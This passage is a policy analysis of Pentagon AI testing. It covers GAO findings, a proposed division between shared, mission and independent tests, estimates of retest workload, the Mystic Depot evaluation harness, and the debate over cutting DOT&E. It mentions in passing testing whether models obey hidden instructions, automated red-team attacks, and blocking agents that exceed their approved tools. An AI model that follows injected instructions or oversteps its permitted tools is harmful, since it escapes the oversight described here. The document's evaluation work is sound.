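GAO also surveyed officials on ten selected AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten selected projects can't show how common the problem is among the 378. Even if GAO had drawn the ten at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. But the AI manual requires the test strategy to include a monitoring plan, so an official who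 has written that strategy should know whether the project will be monitored.

The council that was supposed to help the components share their experience did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. During that time, four components had problems that they thought more collaboration could have eased. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* cited inconsistent interpretations of the guidance as an example of what the council could resolve. The department agreed to give the council a charter and address the staffing gap, but CDAO officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being restructured.

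The services may have enough people to make up for the small central staff, but the department would struggle to show it. It planned to mark AI jobs in its personnel system by September 2026 and told GAO that it needed more money to finish defining and identifying its AI workforce. Without a complete list of those workers, nobody can say how many could run a retest.

### Who should test what

The department could avoid a lot of repeated work by dividing the tests into three layers.

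| Test | Who runs it | When | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared test of the model | A central team, for every user | Once per release | How often a new language model invents facts or obeys hidden instructions |
| Mission test | The service that uses the model | After the shared test, in a depth that depends on the risk | Whether the drone's commander gets correct and timely answers from it |
| Independent operational test | An operational test agency, with DOT&E reviewing the plan and the results | Before the first high-risk use and after a major change | A field trial in which other soldiers hide from the drone |

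This would not require a new organisation. CDAO officials already describe a federated approach, in which their office issues guidance and the components carry it out. The department still lacks a central team with enough people to test each release. If that team reported to CDAO, which runs Agent Network and GenAI.mil, CDAO would be testing models it wants to field. The team could instead report to the research and engineering office, which oversees developmental testing, but CDAO has been part of that office since August 2025. DOT&E is independent, but by law it may not be responsible for developmental testing. A reasonable compromise would be for the research and engineering office to run the shared tests and for DOT&E to examine a random sample of them.

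Someone other than the program manager should decide which uses are high risk, because a lower rating saves the manager time and money. A simple rule would be to rate a use as high risk if an error could kill people before anyone was likely to notice it. The drone's marks would be high risk once they started going directly to a missile unit. The rating also has to change when the use changes, so an agent that drafts supply plans would move up a level when the department let it propose targets.

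The central team would need a register of which uses depend on which model and version. With it, testers who discovered that a language model misreads map coordinates could warn every affected headquarters the same day.

### How much work the retests would take

A rough sum shows why the division of labour matters. Assume 100 uses of AI, four updates a year for each, and two person-weeks per retest. That comes to

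100 × 4 × 2 = 800 person-weeks a year,

or the full-time work of 20 people at 40 working weeks each.

Suppose each retest consists of one person-week on the model itself and one on the mission, and the 100 uses rely on only ten models. A central team could then spend four person-weeks testing each release, four times as much as any user did before. These shared tests would take 10 × 4 × 4 = 160 person-weeks, and the mission tests would still take 400.

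Setting the length of each retest by risk reduces the mission testing further. If 60 uses are low risk, 30 medium and ten high, the services might spend a day on each low-risk retest, a week on each medium-risk one and three weeks on each high-risk one. The mission tests would then take 48 + 120 + 120 = 288 person-weeks.

| Arrangement | Shared tests | Mission tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every user tests everything | None | 800, including the model | 800 |
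| Shared tests of each model | 160 | 400 | 560 |
| Shared tests and risk levels | 160 | 288 | 448 |

The total falls by 44%, even though testers spend more time on each model release and each high-risk use. The department should probably spend most of the saving on operational tests. If a team of ten testers ran an independent three-week field trial once a year for each of the ten high-risk uses, the trials would take 300 person-weeks. The total, including the retests, would then be 748 person-weeks, which is still less than the original.

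All the inputs are invented, and two person-weeks is a small allowance. In the 30-day timetable, grading 1,000 answers from a language model took four person-weeks, not counting tests with officers. If all 378 reported uses needed four retests a year, the simple arrangement would occupy 76 people and the least labor-intensive one about 42, assuming the same mix of risks and the same number of uses per model. Monthly updates would triple both figures.

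Staffing for the annual average would also leave too few testers in the busiest months. Each release takes about 11 person-weeks to test under the arrangement that needs the least labor. If six of the ten models had new versions in the same month, testers would have 67 person-weeks of work to finish in four weeks. That would take 17 people, whereas 11 would be enough if the work were spread evenly over the year. The department would have to train reserve testers, borrow them from the services, or let the low-risk uses wait.

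Staff have deployed more than 60,000 agents through GenAI.mil, and checking each for just one hour a year would take 1,500 person-weeks. Nobody will do that much checking, so testers would have to approve a small number of templates, each with a fixed set of tools, and have software block any agent that goes beyond its template.

### Mystic Depot and other shared tools

The testing system that the Defense Innovation Unit requested in March 2026 could do some of this work. The project, called Mystic Depot and shared with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, has two parts. One is an evaluation harness, software that connects to any vendor's model, gives it test cases, scores the results and writes a report. The other is a set of benchmarks, or standard tasks with scoring rules. The government intends to use the harness "across multiple programs", according to the solicitation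 quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026). The harness must work on unclassified networks, in classified clouds and on computers with no outside connection, and it must run automated red-team attacks.

The benchmark requirements are sensible. According to ExecutiveGov, vendors must break the skills a mission needs into measurable tasks, make the benchmarks hard to game, and set performance baselines with open models. An open model makes a good baseline because the government can keep its own copy. Peck reported that the results must also be in a form decision-makers can act on.

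Companies had 13 days to respond, but the Defense Innovation Unit does not appear to have announced an award since. A good harness would make the tests cheaper to run, but people would still have to write the questions, decide what counts as a good answer and test the model with its users.

Shared benchmarks also use up questions quickly. Testing ten models, each with four releases a year, would take 40 runs. If testers retire each question after ten uses, as suggested for the drone's test pictures, a benchmark of 1,000 questions would need 4,000 new ones a year. If each of the 100 users ran it after every update to the model they use, it would need 40,000. It is therefore much better to run the benchmark once per release and share the results.

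The government should own the test questions and the scoring method. War on the Rocks criticised the department's reliance on vendors' benchmarks as a "rent-a-bench" approach. A company that sells both the benchmark and a model has a conflict of interest, and an army that doesn't own the questions may lose them when the contract ends. The civilian government has taken a step in this direction. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a service from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that grades models on data exclusive to the platform. Military testers could leave the testing of some general skills to such a service and concentrate on military ones.

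Memorandum 11 adds a planned test range, which Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* described as being for national security uses of AI. The department does not appear to have announced a site, a budget or an opening date. A single site would be hard to equip for every system, because the drone needs fields, nets, vehicles and jammers, while an agent needs isolated copies of military networks. Existing ranges could probably serve the drone if they had more radio emitters, so a new range should perhaps start with the isolated networks.

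Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* reported that the memorandum also orders a joint strategy for managing AI risk. Small Wars Journal listed exchanges of data and models between secure networks among the memorandum's measures. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz both welcomed parts of it. Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, argued that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it and asked Congress to fund independent evaluation. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, doubted that the administration would keep its promises on accountability. War on the Rocks pointed out that the memorandum gave no office overall responsibility for assurance and directed no money to assurance.

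Edwards (2026), in *Istari Wins DOW OTA for Mission Engineering Automation Testbed*, reported an agreement worth up to $50 million for a related project, a reusable test environment that combines live exercises with simulations. The project, whose backers include DOT&E, is meant to study how systems work together on a mission, so it may eventually be useful for testing AI, but its designers would have to add tests specific to models.

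### Where to keep the results

Other people can reuse test results only if they can find and understand them. The two-month loss of access in 2025 showed the danger of depending on one contractor's repository, and GAO asked whether Congress or the department should create a government one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposed a central repository under CDAO that would record performance over time and lessons from each use. It also recommended separate benchmarks for different regional commands, since a model that works in Europe may do badly in the Pacific.

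The repository should hold failures and abandoned tests as well as successes. If five units test a model and only the two that liked it file their results, a sixth unit will get a very misleading picture of the model. The repository should also hold contracts. According to GAO, the department's policies don't require it to collect lessons from buying AI, so the staff of one program may never see the wording that secured an earlier program's access to training data.

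A central record of weaknesses would be extremely valuable to an enemy. The department could keep model versions, test conditions and summary results in a widely accessible catalogue, but give details of successful attacks only to people who need them. Test questions should be stored separately from both, where developers cannot access them.

### Accepting another service's results

Congress has told the military services to accept one another's security approvals for software, but this remains "largely aspirational", according to War on the Rocks. Test results for AI models will probably be harder to share, because a model's usefulness depends more on the mission than a network's security does.

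A service can still reuse a great deal if it works out what differs between its own use and the one already tested.

| What differs | What the second service can reuse | What it still has to test |
|---|---|---|
| Only the unit | Nearly everything | That the system is installed correctly |
| Documents or standing instructions | Tests of the model's general weaknesses | Answers about its own documents |
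| Terrain or enemy | Tests of the hardware and software | Performance in the new conditions |
| Users | Tests of the model and the system | The new users working with the system |
| Consequences of an error | The raw data | Enough new cases to meet a stricter limit |

Suppose the army has checked 300 reports from a language model and found no invented vehicles. That supports an invention rate of at most about 1%, which may be good enough for maintenance notes. A targeting cell that can tolerate only one invention in 1,000 reports needs to check about 2,700 more, even if it uses the same model in the same way.

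A total score can also mislead when users ask different mixes of questions. Suppose a model answers 98% of routine questions correctly but only 70% of questions about map coordinates. If a tenth of the shared benchmark is about coordinates, the model scores 95%. An artillery headquarters that asks about coordinates half the time would get only 84% correct answers. The shared report should give a score for each type of question, so that every user can calculate the total for its own mix.

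Test results can't be reused for another copy of a system unless someone can establish that the two versions match, including any compression done to run it on a smaller computer. For agents, even a matching version may not be enough, because each copy has its own memory.

Shared testing also spreads mistakes. If ten services rely on a single test that misses a fault, all ten will field the faulty model, whereas if each had tested it separately, one might have found the fault and warned the others. A second team should therefore repeat perhaps one shared test in five, with its own questions. In the example with ten models, that would add 32 person-weeks a year, which seems a modest amount of work.

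### The dispute over speed and independence

The department's leaders have a strong argument for faster fielding. GAO found in June 2025 that 79 major programs expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, compared with ten years for 82 programs in 2019. In the meantime, soldiers have to fight with the equipment they already have. Hegseth said in November 2025 that the department wanted to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", which means accepting that more purchases will be flawed so that troops are less likely to go without. The Pentagon also said that cutting DOT&E would remove duplicated work and show more trust in the services.

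Some outsiders agree in part. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force Secretary, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that DOT&E was valuable but burdensome, and that scaling it back might make some sense because its scope had grown. According to Defense One, former officials thought the cut might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety, since the services still run their own tests.

Other former officials were much more worried. Robert Behler, who led DOT&E in President Trump's first term, doubted that 30 people could do the work Congress requires, CBS News reported. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer under President Biden, feared that the Air Force's test centre might lack the influence to get problems fixed. On AI in particular, the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* quoted the institute's chief AI scientist,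 Heidy Khlaaf, who saw the cut as a sign of faster adoption without rigorous checks. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* argued that a lack of proper evaluation is the core problem in the department's rapid adoption of AI.

Both sides care about soldiers' lives, so it helps to compare the risks directly. Let *c* be the number of casualties a system prevents each month, *d* the number of months that testing delays it, *p* the chance that the test finds a serious fault which the army then fixes, and *L* the casualties that fault would otherwise cause. Testing before fielding saves lives on balance if

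*pL* > *cd*.

If the drone prevents two casualties a month and an undiscovered fault would cause 15, a one-month test is worthwhile when the chance of finding such a fault is above 13%. A six-month test is worthwhile only when the chance is above 80%. The leaders are therefore right that long delays can make a good test harmful.

But a chance above 13% is quite plausible. In the nine years before fiscal 2025, only about half of DOT&E's verdicts on effectiveness were favourable. Many of the systems without a favourable verdict would not have caused casualties, and large weapon programs differ from small drones. Still, the record gives little reason to assume that new systems usually work. The army can also keep the test and reduce *d* by fielding the drone for use on open ground first.

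GAO's December 2025 report on iterative testing is the best evidence on how to shorten the delay. According to GAO, the underlying cause of lateness is often an unrealistic plan that assumed the system would pass its tests, though programs often blame the problems that testing found. GAO recommended four practices: involve testers early, test in repeated cycles, use digital models of the system that stay linked to its design data, and keep asking users what they think. The department's policies for major programs and the middle tier largely lacked these practices, although its policies for urgent and software programs contained some of them.

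This supports the leaders' complaint that the old sequence of tests found many faults too late to fix cheaply, but it gives much less support to their remedy. Testers who join a program at the start and stay for every cycle probably need to spend more time on it during development, even if the final test is shorter. The services could provide most of that time, but a letter released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026) refers to the services also reducing their test capabilities. According to the letter, the department had acted on none of GAO's 13 recommendations by August 2026, although it had at least partly agreed with 12 of them.

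GAO's evidence also has limits. The practices come from leading companies, whose customers don't usually try to defeat the product, so the practices may not speed up weapons testing as much as GAO hopes. GAO also finished its analysis before Hegseth's reforms of November 2025, which included modernising test facilities and reducing oversight.

The critics can't point to a confirmed case in which the cut let a faulty weapon reach troops. This is only weak evidence that the cut was harmless, because faults can take years to show up in the field and the cut shrank the office that would document them. The letter also said that all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026, which makes it harder for outsiders to compare results before and after the cut.

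There is also little public evidence that cutting DOT&E has made fielding faster. The department projected savings of $300 million a year, and the letter asked which study had produced that figure. A report to Congress on how the reorganisation had affected testing was overdue in May 2026. For AI, the gap in oversight on the fast routes probably matters more than how many posts DOT&E has, and GAO has asked Congress to consider whether to make DOT&E's duty to oversee middle-tier programs explicit.

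The department could settle much of the argument by publishing how many days each delayed program waited for DOT&E's approval and how many it spent fixing faults found in testing. If most of the delay was waiting, there would be a good case for less oversight, or for more staff to approve plans faster. If most of it was repairs, cutting oversight would save little time, and some of those faults would reach soldiers unrepaired.
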